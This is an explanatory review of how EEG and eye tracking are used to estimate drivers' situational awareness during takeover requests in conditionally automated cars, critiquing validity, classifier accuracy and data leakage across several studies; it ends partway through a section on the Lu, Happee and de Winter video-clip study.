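# Measuring situational awareness with EEG and eye tracking in automated driving: which signals are reliable

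## Situational awareness, takeover requests and the two instruments

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. The idea comes from military aviation, and researchers now study it in air traffic control, surgery, shipping and driving. It matters to car makers because a car that drives itself for long stretches and then hands back control depends on the driver to make sense of the traffic within seconds, and the car cannot directly detect whether the driver has done so. Researchers have tried to infer situational awareness from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and from eye tracking, which records where a person is looking. Both methods are attractive because they run continuously and require no action from the driver. But they measure voltage and eye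 position, so researchers need evidence that these signals reflect awareness.

### A takeover, step by step

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Takeovers matter most at Level 3, conditional automation. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, defines Level 3 as a system that does all of the driving but relies on a user to respond to requests to intervene and to certain failures. Unlike at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road throughout, a Level 3 driver may turn to what researchers call a non-driving task, such as watching a film or answering work email.

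When the car meets conditions it cannot handle, such as roadworks, heavy rain or the end of the motorway, it issues a takeover request, typically a tone and a warning on the display. The driver has to notice the request, stop the non-driving task, look up, and return hands and feet to the controls. Meanwhile, the driver glances at the road, mirrors and instruments and forms some picture of the traffic. The driver then switches off the automation by braking, steering or pressing a button.

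The physical part of a takeover is easy to time, because sensors in the wheel and pedals register it. The mental part can lag well behind. A driver may have both hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake without knowing that another car is overtaking. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission list several requirements for a takeover request, including a clear signal to more than one sense and enough time for the driver to gain situational awareness. A tone is simple to specify, but how much time is enough depends on what the particular driver has understood, which steering wheel sensors can't measure.

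Few such cars are on the road in late 2026. China approved its first two models in December 2025, for pilot operation in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing (TechNode, *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving*, 2025). Mercedes has paused its Level 3 system, and BMW has dropped its own (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026).

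### Perception, comprehension, projection

The usual definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Endsley first set it out formally in 1988, with three levels: perception of the elements in the surroundings, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what they will do in the near future.

Suppose a car is driving itself in the right-hand lane of a German motorway. Cones close that lane 300 metres ahead, and the car issues a takeover request. Perception means that the driver sees the cones, the lorry in front with its left indicator flashing, and, in the mirror, a fast car approaching in the left lane. Comprehension means combining these observations to understand that the lane is ending, that the lorry also needs to move left, and that the fast car is about to fill the gap. Projection means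 predicting that, in the next few seconds, the lorry will pull out, the fast car will brake hard behind it, and a driver who moves left now will end up between the two. It is safer to slow down and merge once both have gone.

Drivers can fail at any of these points. One may never check the mirror, while another sees both the fast car and the lorry's indicator but does not connect them. This difference matters for measurement because eye tracking can show that a driver looked at the mirror without showing what the driver understood. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews that together cover at least 477 studies, found that researchers use eye tracking mainly to measure perception, whereas they have used EEG to measure all three levels.

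Some researchers doubt that situational awareness is a single thing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study people working with automation, have called it "just a label" for a variety of mental activities. Others object that the reasoning is circular, because investigators explain a wrong response by a loss of awareness when their only evidence for the loss is the wrong response. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure what drivers know separately from how well they drive.

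### Asking the driver

The best-tested way to measure situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the driver cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions about the scene. In the motorway example, the experimenter might ask where the nearest vehicle in the left lane was, why the driver could not stay in their own lane, and which vehicle was about to change lanes. The experimenter then scores the answers against what was really there. Under the published guidance, the first freeze comes at least three minutes into a run, later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes, and each lasts at most two minutes, with about 10 to 15 questions. Scores for the three levels should be kept separate, because a driver may do well on perception and badly on projection.

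Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SAGAT detected a difference in awareness where theory predicted one in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that followed the method as intended. That is a strong record, but Endsley invented the test. Critics have also objected that Endsley's figures on how well SAGAT predicts performance rest on results selected for statistical significance, which inflates them. Researchers nevertheless treat SAGAT as the best available ground truth, the direct measure against which they check a physiological signal.

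The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that drivers complete after the drive. They rate how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they could supply (S) and how well they understood the situation (U), and the score is U − (D − S). SART is easy to administer and does not interrupt the drive, but people do not know what they have missed. For example, a driver who never saw the fast car in the mirror has no reason to give their understanding a lower rating. Ratings also depend on how the drive turned out, and because the formula includes demand and supply, the score partly reflects how hard the drive was. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or similar tests found no significant correlation.

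Real-time questioning keeps the simulation running. In its best-known form, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A busy driver may postpone the question. Because the scene stays in view, the driver can look for the answer, and a quick reply may reflect spare capacity more than prior knowledge. In Endsley's comparison, SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. Six of 15 studies found that the questions harmed performance or added to workload, while none of 11 studies found this for SAGAT.

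None of the three methods works well on a real motorway. Traffic can't be frozen while the driver answers questions. A questionnaire at the end of the journey gives one score for the whole drive, which doesn't show what the driver was aware of during the four seconds that mattered. Spoken questions could in principle be asked during the drive, but they sample isolated moments and compete with the road for the driver's attention. A question about the left lane may also prompt the driver to look at a car they had overlooked.

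### How EEG works

Nerve cells in the outer layer of the brain produce tiny currents when they receive signals from other cells. One cell's current is too weak to detect through the skull, but when many thousands of neighbouring cells are active together, their currents add up and produce a voltage of some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the scalp. This voltage is picked up by electrodes, small metal discs usually mounted in a cap, with gel to improve the contact. An amplifier records the voltage between each electrode and a reference electrode hundreds of times a second, so EEG measures the timing of brain activity very precisely. It locates the activity less precisely because the skull and scalp smear the signal, so an electrode over the forehead also picks up activity from further back.

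Researchers can use the Fourier transform to split the EEG recording into rhythms of different frequencies. Band power is the strength of the rhythms within a given frequency range. Three ranges matter for driving: theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). Alpha power over the back of the head rises when people close their eyes and falls when they open them and attend to something. Theta power over the front of the head tends to rise with mental effort, so a given change could reflect awareness or only effort.

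Researchers can also analyse EEG by event. The brain responds to a sound within a fraction of a second, but the response may measure 5 microvolts against background activity of 20. So the experimenter plays the sound many times, cuts out the stretch of recording that follows each one and averages the stretches. The response is the same each time, so it remains in the average, while unrelated activity largely cancels out. With N repetitions, that activity shrinks by a factor of √N, so 100 sounds reduce the 20 microvolts to 2. This average is called an event-related potential. The method is awkward for takeovers because a driver receives only one takeover request. Experimenters can instead play harmless tones throughout the drive, or treat each moment the eye lands on an object as the event.

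Much of the signal that EEG electrodes record comes from the eyes and muscles rather than the brain. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive and the back is negative, so every eye movement shifts the voltage across the forehead, often by more than the brain's own signal. Blinks do the same. Muscles in the jaw, neck and forehead add fast activity that overlaps the beta range. Software can separate the recording into components with different patterns across the scalp, and the analyst discards those that look like blinks or muscle activity, but some contamination usually remains. During a takeover, the driver looks around, turns the head and grips the wheel, all within the few seconds of interest. An analyst who finds more beta power in drivers with good situational awareness therefore has to rule out that those drivers moved more.

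### How eye tracking works

Most eye trackers use a lamp to shine near-infrared light, which people cannot see, at the eye. A camera films the pupil and the lamp's small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image while the reflection stays almost still, so the line from the reflection to the centre of the pupil gives the direction of gaze. Glasses can add other reflections, which the software may mistake for the one on the cornea.

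The tracker needs to be calibrated for each person because eyes differ in shape. The person looks at several points at known positions, and the software matches each position to a pupil-to-reflection line. Any calibration error affects all later gaze estimates. At a distance of 70 centimetres, an error of two degrees shifts the estimated gaze point by about two and a half centimetres, enough to move a glance from the edge of a mirror to whatever is beside it.

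When a person looks at a scene, the eye pauses on one spot, often for a few tenths of a second, and then jumps to the next. The pauses are called fixations and the jumps saccades, and people take in most visual information during fixations. Software commonly separates the two by speed, classifying eye movements faster than a set limit as saccades. Experimenters then mark out areas of interest, such as the left mirror, the road ahead and the driver's phone, and calculate how many fixations fell on each, how long the gaze stayed there in total (dwell time) and how soon after the takeover request it first arrived.

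Gaze dispersion describes how widely the looks are spread. One version of it, gaze entropy, uses the share of time p spent on each area i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A driver who looks only at the road ahead scores 0, and one who divides the time equally among four areas scores 2. A high score is not good in itself, because at the roadworks the driver should spend far more time looking at the mirror and the cones than at the hills.

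Head-worn trackers look like spectacles, with cameras pointing at the eyes and another filming the scene ahead. They keep the eyes in view wherever the driver turns, but they record gaze as a point in a video that moves with the head, so a person or a program still has to identify the object at that point. Dashboard cameras suit production cars better because the driver doesn't have to wear anything and the camera stays fixed relative to the mirrors and windscreen. However, they have to estimate the position of the head as well as the eyes, and they can lose track of the eyes when the driver bends over a phone or looks over a shoulder, as drivers do around a takeover.

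### What "reliable" means

A researcher can trust a signal from either instrument to the extent that it is repeatable, valid, specific and usable. A repeatable signal gives the same result when the same driver is in the same situation again. A valid signal agrees with ground truth, such as a SAGAT score. A specific signal responds to awareness and not to effort, light or movement. A usable signal works for most drivers in a real car.

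A signal can be repeatable without being specific to situational awareness. A driver's pupils widen by much the same amount each time the car enters the same dark tunnel, so pupil width is repeatable. But they also widen when the driver has noticed nothing on the road, so the widening isn't specific to situational awareness.

Researchers have studied these properties very unevenly, with validity receiving the most attention. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no figures for repeatability in the reviews of physiological measures. As for usability, only 12 per cent of the studies in one review of eye tracking among drivers took place in real-life settings. Tests of validity are limited by the consistency of the ground truth. If that consistency is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even a perfect signal of awareness will correlate with the ground truth at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71.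 In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A modest correlation with SAGAT may therefore reflect a weak signal, a poor set of questions, or both.

### The evidence up to 2020

Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Purdue University and Ford searched seven databases for experiments that combined at least one physiological measurement with at least one direct test of awareness. Their review, *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, covers 25 studies of driving and several other kinds of work. It appeared in print in 2023 but went online in November 2020, so it includes no later studies.

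Eye tracking was the most common method. Ten studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of these found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. Some of these correlations could be due to chance, because a study that tests ten independent measures, none of them related to awareness, still has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But chance is a less likely explanation here because the correlations follow a pattern. They appear for what Zhang and colleagues call conscious eye movements, such as the number of fixations and the dwell time, and not for blink rate or pupil width, which people control less.

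Four of six studies found a correlation between heart measures and a direct test of situational awareness. Heart rate also changes with workload.

Only three studies used EEG. All three found positive correlations with scores from SAGAT or other questioning. This was the most consistent result in the review, but also the most weakly supported, given that experiments with null results often go unpublished. Zhang and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from it. They called for more data, collected methodically, and for models that relate a wider range of physiological measurements to direct tests of awareness. Later experiments supply some of that data, including simultaneous recordings of drivers' brain activity and eye movements.

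## EEG and eye tracking combined: thirty drivers in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues wanted more experiments that record physiological signals and test awareness directly in the same people. Purdue University and Ford, the institutions behind that review, ran one. Researchers recorded the EEG and eye movements of thirty people in a simulated Level 3 car and asked them SAGAT questions about the traffic after each takeover request. Of the several papers from this experiment, one analyses gaze alone, another combines EEG and eye-tracking measures in one model, and a third uses eye movements to choose which moments of EEG to analyse. Because all the papers use data from the same thirty people, agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments.

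### Three drives per person

Each participant made three drives. In each, the car first drove itself while the participant did a non-driving task. When the takeover request came, the participant looked around to gather the information needed to take control, and then completed a SAGAT.

The non-driving task changed from drive to drive. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Using eye-tracking to investigate the effects of pre-takeover visual engagement*, name the three tasks as the Surrogate Reference Task, a peripheral detection task and a monitoring task. In the standard form of the Surrogate Reference Task, the person has to find a slightly larger circle on a screen of similar ones. This stands in for activities that keep the eyes on a display, such as reading email. In a peripheral detection task, the person responds whenever a signal appears away from the centre of vision. Drivers therefore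 used their eyes in quite different ways before the takeover request.

This was a sensible way to produce a range of situational awareness. If all the drivers had watched the road throughout, most would probably have scored well, leaving little variation for any signal to predict. For the combined model, the researchers used EEG and gaze measures only from the period after the request, shortly before the SAGAT.

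The design has a weakness, though. SAGAT scores differed significantly between some of the tasks, and a task can affect the recordings in ways unrelated to awareness. Someone who has just spent minutes searching a screen may be more tired, or may start with their eyes pointing down. Suppose that 80 per cent of drives after one task ended in high awareness, 60 per cent after another and 25 per cent after the third. A model that could only identify the preceding task would label 72 per cent of drives correctly without detecting anything about the driver's grasp of the traffic. Labelling every drive "high" would be correct for 55 per cent. Comparing drivers who had all done the same task would rule out this problem.

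### What the drivers looked at

Liang and colleagues found that drivers who spent longer looking at the driving scene after the takeover request had better overall SAGAT scores, as did drivers whose gaze was more dispersed. Measures of where drivers looked were the most promising for distinguishing the tasks that led to different SAGAT scores.

The two findings are more useful together than separately. Imagine two drivers who each spend half of their time on the road ahead. One divides the other half equally between the two mirrors, the other between a phone and the dashboard. Gaze entropy is the same for both:

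H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 1.5

Gaze entropy can fail to distinguish a driver who watches the traffic all of the time from one who watches it only half of the time. Time spent looking at the driving scene separates these two drivers, but it doesn't identify a driver who stares at the lorry in front and never checks a mirror. Entropy helps in that case.

A later experiment at the University of Waterloo partly supports the result on dispersion. Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, also simulated a Level 3 takeover and used SAGAT. They calculated gaze entropy from the time drivers spent looking at each of six areas, so the maximum was log₂ 6, or about 2.6. Drivers with higher SAGAT scores spread their gaze over several areas. However, when the team split the recording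 into three time windows, higher entropy went with higher awareness only in the last, which ran from when the driver perceived the hazard to the end.

One possible reason is that a wide search before the driver has found the hazard may mean that the driver doesn't know where to look, whereas looking around afterwards means checking whether there is room to act. The result could also be due to chance, since the team looked at three time windows and found the relationship in only one. Even if the result is sound, it is hard to use, because the informative window starts when the driver perceives the hazard, which is one of the things the car would need to detect.

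### One model for both instruments

Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2022), in *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, built a prediction model that uses eye tracking alone. The Purdue and Ford team of Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked whether EEG improves the prediction in *Multimodal Sensing and Computational Intelligence for Situation Awareness Classification in Autonomous Driving*. They reduced the recordings after the takeover request to 23 features, each a single number that summarises part of a recording, such as dwell time on a mirror or average theta power at one electrode.

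They then trained classifiers to predict the driver's level of awareness, as measured by SAGAT. A classifier is a program that learns a rule for predicting labels from features, using examples whose labels are known. The team compared five kinds of classifier, several ways of turning SAGAT scores into labels, and different selections of features. A neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums, did best, with an accuracy of 90.6 per cent. The optimal model used 11 features. Combining the instruments also gave better predictions than using only one.

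The classifier did better with 11 features than with 23, which can happen when there is little data. Thirty people doing three drives each gives about 90 drives, or roughly four for each of the 23 features. With so few, a classifier easily learns patterns that are in the sample only by chance. For instance, if three drivers with poor awareness happened to blink unusually often, the classifier would treat frequent blinking as a sign of poor awareness, and that rule would fail on the next group. Removing weak features leaves fewer chance patterns to learn.

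The advantage over a single sensor supports combining them, but a car maker would want to know how large it is. A dashboard camera costs little and the driver can ignore it, while EEG requires electrodes on the head. A gain of 15 percentage points might justify wearing them, but a gain of two hardly would.

*Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a review by Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes feature-level fusion from decision-level fusion. Yang and colleagues used feature-level fusion, in which one model receives features from both instruments. This method is simple and can pick up combinations, such as a long look at the mirror together with a particular EEG pattern. But one noisy sensor can spoil the whole prediction, and the sensors' different time scales are hard to reconcile. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own model, which produces a probability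 of high awareness, and a final step combines the probabilities. If the EEG model gives 0.8 and the gaze model 0.6, and EEG has a weight of two-thirds, the combined probability is about 0.73. The EEG model still works when the driver looks over a shoulder and the camera loses the eyes, which is an advantage during a takeover because such losses are likely then.

### Reading the EEG when the eye lands

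Averaging the EEG over the whole period after a takeover request mixes very different moments. In the roadworks example, it would combine the driver's glances at the lorry, the mirror and the hills. Eye tracking separates these glances but can't show what the driver understood from them.

Fixation-related band power combines the two recordings to avoid both problems. Yang, Liang and colleagues first presented the approach at a conference, in *Assessment of Situation Awareness in Automated Driving Using Eye-fixation Related EEG Analysis* (2022), and later reported it in full in *An Eye-Fixation Related Electroencephalography Technique for Predicting Situation Awareness* (2024).

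The researchers first choose the key objects that could affect how well the driver takes over. At the roadworks these would be the cones, the lorry and the fast car behind. The eye tracker records when each fixation on a key object begins. The researchers then cut out the stretch of EEG that follows each of these fixations and calculate its alpha and theta power at the different electrodes. They label each stretch using the driver's SAGAT answers. If the driver later answers the question about the lorry correctly, the stretches that followed fixations on the lorry count as examples of awareness, and if the answer is wrong, they count as examples of its absence.

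Next, the team looked for the parts of the head where band power differed between right and wrong answers. Drivers differ a great deal in their EEG, so a simple comparison could mislead. If the five people with the strongest alpha rhythm also happened to know the most, alpha would appear to predict awareness. Yang and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects models, which allow for each person's own level. In its simplest form, such a model for fixation j of driver i is

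Pᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁cᵢⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where P is the band power, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, u is the amount by which that driver usually differs from the average, and e is whatever remains. The quantity of interest is β₁, the change in power that goes with a correct answer once u has absorbed the differences between people. Alpha and theta power over frontal and temporal areas (the front and sides of the head) turned out to be related to awareness. A neural network based on these regions predicted it with 88 per cent accuracy.

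This is slightly below the combined classifier's 90.6 per cent, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the combined classifier assesses the driver's overall awareness, whereas the fixation method assesses awareness of particular objects. The fixation method could in principle be much more useful, because the car could warn the driver about the specific object they had overlooked, such as the fast car in the left lane.

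The labels are imprecise. A driver may look at a lorry five times and realise only on the last look that it is about to pull out, but the EEG from all five looks is labelled as showing awareness. Guessing adds more errors. If a question has four possible answers and 60 per cent of drivers know the right one, another 10 per cent will guess it, so one in seven correct answers comes from a driver who didn't know. The method also can't register an object the driver never looked at directly, although a driver may notice a car in peripheral vision. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) examined how well gaze reveals awareness of individual road users in *Measuring Driver Perception*.

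Repeated looks at one object can also make a test unfair. If four of the five stretches for the lorry go into the training data and the fifth into the test data, the model has trained on four near-copies of the test case, each with the same label. For a fair test, researchers need to keep all the fixations from a drive, and preferably all those from a driver, together in either the training data or the test data. They also need to choose the brain regions without using the test data, so that the test cases don't influence the model.

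### Matching clocks, and what the eyes do to the EEG

The fixation method depends on knowing when the eye landed. The EEG amplifier and the eye tracker have separate clocks, which run at slightly different speeds. If the speeds differ by 50 parts per million, the recordings will be 0.18 seconds apart after an hour, about as long as a short fixation. The analyst may then attribute the EEG from a glance at the mirror to the lorry. The usual remedy is to send a pulse to both recordings at intervals and stretch one recording until the pulses line up.

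Smaller, random timing errors affect averaged voltage more than band power. When an analyst averages the voltage after many events, timing errors with a standard deviation of σ seconds multiply the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by exp(−2π²f²σ²). A standard deviation of 20 milliseconds leaves a 10 hertz alpha wave at only 45 per cent of its true size, because peaks in some stretches partly cancel troughs in others. The analyst calculates band power for each stretch before averaging, which prevents this cancellation, so a small error only shifts the window slightly.

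Eye movements are a harder problem because a fixation always follows a saccade. The electrical disturbance from the saccade therefore recurs at the same point relative to each fixation and survives averaging. The disturbance is also larger for larger saccades, and looking at a side mirror takes a larger saccade than looking at the lorry ahead. If drivers answered more questions correctly about the lorry than about the mirror, EEG differences caused only by eye movements would appear to predict awareness.

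Signals from the frontal and temporal areas that Yang and colleagues identified need particular care. Frontal electrodes are closest to the eyes, whose slow voltage shifts overlap with the theta band, and temporal electrodes lie over muscles that close the jaw. Brain activity related to awareness may well occur in these areas too. A good check is to remove the electrodes most exposed to eye and muscle signals and see whether the accuracy holds.

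A third difficulty is that fixations come too fast. The brain's response to a new image can last for half a second or more, by which time the eye has often moved on. The recorded voltage y at time t is then a sum of overlapping responses r to fixations that began at times tₖ:

y(t) = Σ r(t − tₖ) + noise

Because the gaps between fixations vary, regression can recover the response to a single fixation from the sum of overlapping responses. This doesn't carry over directly to band power, since the power of two overlapping waves is not the sum of their separate powers. A window of T seconds can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 1/T hertz apart, so a quarter of a second gives steps of 4 hertz, barely enough to tell theta from alpha. A longer window separates them better but includes the response to the next object. If drivers who understand a scene also hold their fixations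 longer, their windows will contain less of this overlap, and their EEG will differ because of fixation duration, which an eye tracker can measure on its own.

### A second experiment with EEG and eye events

Wascher, Alyan and colleagues (2023) in Dortmund avoided the clock problem by not using an eye tracker. In *Tracking drivers' minds*, they had people manually drive a simulated route of about 51 kilometres, through motorway, country road and town, while wearing a cap with 32 electrodes. They used the voltage disturbance from the eyes to detect blinks and sideways saccades, which they found by separating the EEG into components and examining those that carried eye movements. They treated the end of each saccade as the start of a fixation, so they knew when the eye landed but not what it landed on.

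The team aligned the EEG with the road using a method similar to the pulses described above. The simulator sent speed and steering data to the EEG system 100 times a second, and the team calculated the car's position from its speed. To stop small errors from building up, they corrected the position at 85 known points along the route. They could then assign every blink and saccade to one of 5,000 10-metre segments of road.

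The researchers then sorted the segments into low, medium and high task load according to the balance of alpha and theta power. Drivers went more slowly and steered more in the high-load segments, which is at least consistent with the labels. About a tenth of a second after a blink, EEG electrodes at the back of the head record a small negative voltage, which Wascher and colleagues associate with attention to what has just come into view. This voltage shrank from 1.72 microvolts at low task load to 0.62 at high. The corresponding response after a fixation also weakened.

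Responses were also generally stronger when the eyes moved away from the road ahead than when they returned to it. Before the eyes returned, the EEG showed signs of preparation, and alpha power fell on the side of the brain opposite the target. Wascher and colleagues suggest that something at the roadside draws the eyes away almost by reflex, while the driver plans the look back.

The experiment is good evidence that analysts can measure EEG responses to natural eye movements in driving, without flashing lights or extra tones. It did not test situational awareness, so it cannot validate fixation-related band power as a measure of it. If the response to a fixation also depends on task load and on where the eye moved from, a difference between right and wrong SAGAT answers could reflect either of these rather than awareness. Yang and colleagues' method would be more convincing if it still worked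 when comparing fixations on the same object after eye movements of similar size and direction.

Technical problems also made the data from five of the 20 participants unusable, and the remaining 15 were all between 20 and 26 years old. The EEG cleaning was fairly lenient. The team discarded components that a program rated as no more than 30 per cent likely to come from the brain, so components that probably came from elsewhere could remain.

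### How much is 90.6 per cent?

An accuracy of 90.6 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how the drives divide between "high" and "low" awareness. If half fall in each class, guessing gets 50 per cent, and 90.6 is excellent. But if 72 of 90 drives are high and 18 are low, labelling every drive "high" already gets 80 per cent. A model that gets all the high drives right and half of the low ones would then score 81 out of 90, or 90 per cent, while missing nine of the 18 drives that are most important to detect. It is therefore better to report both the share of low-awareness drives that a model detects and the share of high-awareness drives that it wrongly flags.

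The choice of dividing line also affects how hard the classification is. Splitting the drives at the median score makes the classes about equal, but it separates a driver with six correct answers from one with seven, and SAGAT isn't precise enough for that difference to be meaningful. Researchers can instead compare only the best and worst drives. This raises accuracy, but a system in a real car would have to classify the drives in the middle too. Yang and colleagues compared labelling strategies, so the 90.6 per cent accuracy depends on a particular choice of labels as well as on the EEG and eye-tracking data.

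Some of the uncertainty in the 90.6 per cent accuracy comes from the number of drives. With 90 independent test cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 83 to 95 per cent. The actual interval should be wider because each person's three drives are not independent. No whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 90.6 per cent (81 gives 90.0 and 82 gives 91.1), so the figure must be an average over repeated tests or come from a different number of cases.

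Trying many models and keeping the best also inflates the score if the same cases are used to choose the model and to test it. If 20 models guessed at random between two equally common classes, the best would score about 60 per cent on 90 drives. So selection could add some points to Yang and colleagues' result, but it could not raise a score from chance level to 90.6 per cent.

A more serious threat is that a model may learn to recognise the driver. EEGs differ between people because of skull thickness, cap fit and the natural frequency of their alpha rhythm, and some people are consistently better at taking in traffic. If two of a driver's three drives are in the training data, both labelled "high", the model can match the third to the same person and give it the same label. It would often be right without having found any sign of awareness. Training the model on 29 drivers, testing it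 on the remaining one, and repeating until every driver has been left out once would rule this out. A car maker could then use the resulting accuracy to estimate how well the model would work for new customers, which it could not do if the same drivers appeared in both the training and test data.

*Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, a 2025 EEG experiment with 11 people, shows how much this can matter. On easy and hard roads, the participants drove by hand in some parts and watched a replay in others, as though the car were driving itself. The researchers tested their models in both ways.

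| What the model had to tell apart | Same drivers in training and test? | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions: manual or replay, easy or hard | Yes | 89.9% | 25% |
| Easy or hard, during replay | No | 82.8% | 50% |
| Easy or hard, during manual driving | No | 78.5% | 50% |
| Manual or replay | No | 69.2% | 50% |
| Easy or hard, manual and replay together | No | 66.7% | 50% |

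The four-way result can be compared with the two-way results because any correct classification among the four conditions also separates manual driving from replay. For familiar drivers, the four-way model must therefore have made that distinction correctly at least 89.9 per cent of the time. A model trained only to make that distinction was correct 69.2 per cent of the time with unseen drivers, a drop of at least 20 points on an easier task. Results also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the model was close to useless for some drivers.

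The same experiment also measured repeatability, which is rare. The EEG measures had a reliability of 0.88 out of 1 within a person but varied considerably between people. This fits the drop in accuracy, since a signal can be stable in each driver and still mean different things in different drivers. The measures concerned the person's engagement in driving, and the experiment did not test what they knew about the traffic, so an EEG signal of situational awareness could be less reliable.

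A car could learn its owner's signals, in which case accuracy for familiar drivers would be the relevant figure. But the car would need labelled examples, so someone would have to give the owner SAGAT questions, presumably in a simulator. Examples from ordinary driving may not be suitable, because a model trained on manual driving and tested on replay scored 58.4 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

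Even a model that works for new drivers could give many false warnings on the road. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of drivers with low awareness and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, and that one takeover in ten involves low awareness. Out of 100 takeovers, it flags nine drivers correctly and nine by mistake, so half of its warnings are false. Sekkati and colleagues say this is likely to cause alert fatigue and loss of trust. They recommend that systems treat such estimates as one input with a stated uncertainty, and adjust their behaviour gradually.

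### Later attempts

Sekkati and colleagues note that most data sets on situational awareness still have fewer than 30 participants, short recordings and laboratory tasks, and that researchers define the ground truth in different ways. By that standard, the Purdue and Ford experiment is one of the larger ones. More recent work on Level 3 driving has mostly taken other approaches. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) predicted awareness from eye tracking, heart rate, skin conductance and driver characteristics. Those sensors are much easier to fit in a car than EEG, but the study doesn't show what EEG would add.

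*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, another study of Level 3 driving, relates eye movements to how quickly drivers take over. Such a link may help predict reaction times, but it can't by itself show that eye movements reflect awareness, because a driver may brake promptly without understanding the traffic.

The closest later test of the combined approach comes from outside driving. In *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, Shen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 31 people who worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of computer tasks modelled on those of a pilot, such as watching gauges and managing fuel. At intervals the experimenters froze the tasks and asked questions about them, as in SAGAT. Shen and colleagues trained a simple model for each of six kinds of sensor, including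 EEG and eye tracking, and combined their outputs by a weighted average, which is decision-level fusion.

The researchers tested the models on data held out from training, though it may have come from the same drivers. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing would do, so they also compared the results with forms of guessing such as assigning labels at random and giving every case the same label. For perception and comprehension, the combined model did significantly better than all of these. EEG contributed the most, followed by eye tracking. This supports the Purdue and Ford finding that EEG carries information that gaze does not, at least for people sitting in front of a screen, who move less than a driver in a takeover.

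For projection, the model did not perform significantly better than giving every case the same label. At the roadworks, such a system might detect that the driver had seen the lorry and understood why its indicator was flashing, but not whether the driver expected the lorry to pull out.

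## Eye tracking alone: predicting what viewers remember of traffic

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, EEG contributed more to the predictions than eye tracking did. But car makers could do without EEG if eye movements alone predicted situational awareness well enough. Zhou and colleagues built a model to test whether they do, and several later studies cite it as evidence that eye tracking alone works. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model had to predict and how the team tested it.

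### Watching a clip and rebuilding the scene

The data come from *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020). Thirty-two people, nearly all male students in their twenties, sat at a monitor with their heads in a support and watched animated clips showing the view from the driver's seat of an automated car. The clips were 1 to 20 seconds long. The car drove at 100 km/h in the middle of three lanes, with five or six other cars around it, some visible only in the mirrors. In 16 of the clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill.

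After each clip, the students had five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing. They then recreated the clip's last moment on a top-down view, placing cars around their own and marking each as faster, slower or equally fast. This resembles SAGAT, except that the students redrew the scene instead of answering questions about it.

The 32 students each saw 33 clips, five of them for practice. (The abstract of Zhou and colleagues' paper swaps the numbers of students and clips.) Zhou and colleagues count 1,056 trials (32 × 33). That total appears to include the practice clips, after which the students were shown the right answer, and all the trials of one student whose eye recordings Lu and colleagues had discarded because of a calibration problem. Together these make up 18 per cent of the trials.

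### From a rebuilt scene to a score

To compare a rebuilt scene with the real one, a program paired the placed cars with the real cars in whichever way gave the smallest total distance. Lu and colleagues then calculated three errors:

- The number error is the difference between the number of cars placed and the true number.
- The distance error adds up the distances between paired cars. A student who put every car on top of their own would score 100 per cent.
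- The speed error is 0 for each pair with the right speed, 1 for an answer one step off, such as "equal" instead of "faster", and 2 for the opposite answer. With five cars, the maximum is 10.

Zhou and colleagues converted each error to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect) and averaged the three. On average, the students were wrong by 1.1 cars, 47 per cent in distance and 2.5 points in speed. If the worst possible values are 5 cars, 100 per cent and 10 points, these averages give

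S = [(1 − 1.1/5) + (1 − 0.47) + (1 − 2.5/10)] / 3 ≈ 0.69

The model's average prediction was 0.71, so these scales are probably close to the ones the team used.

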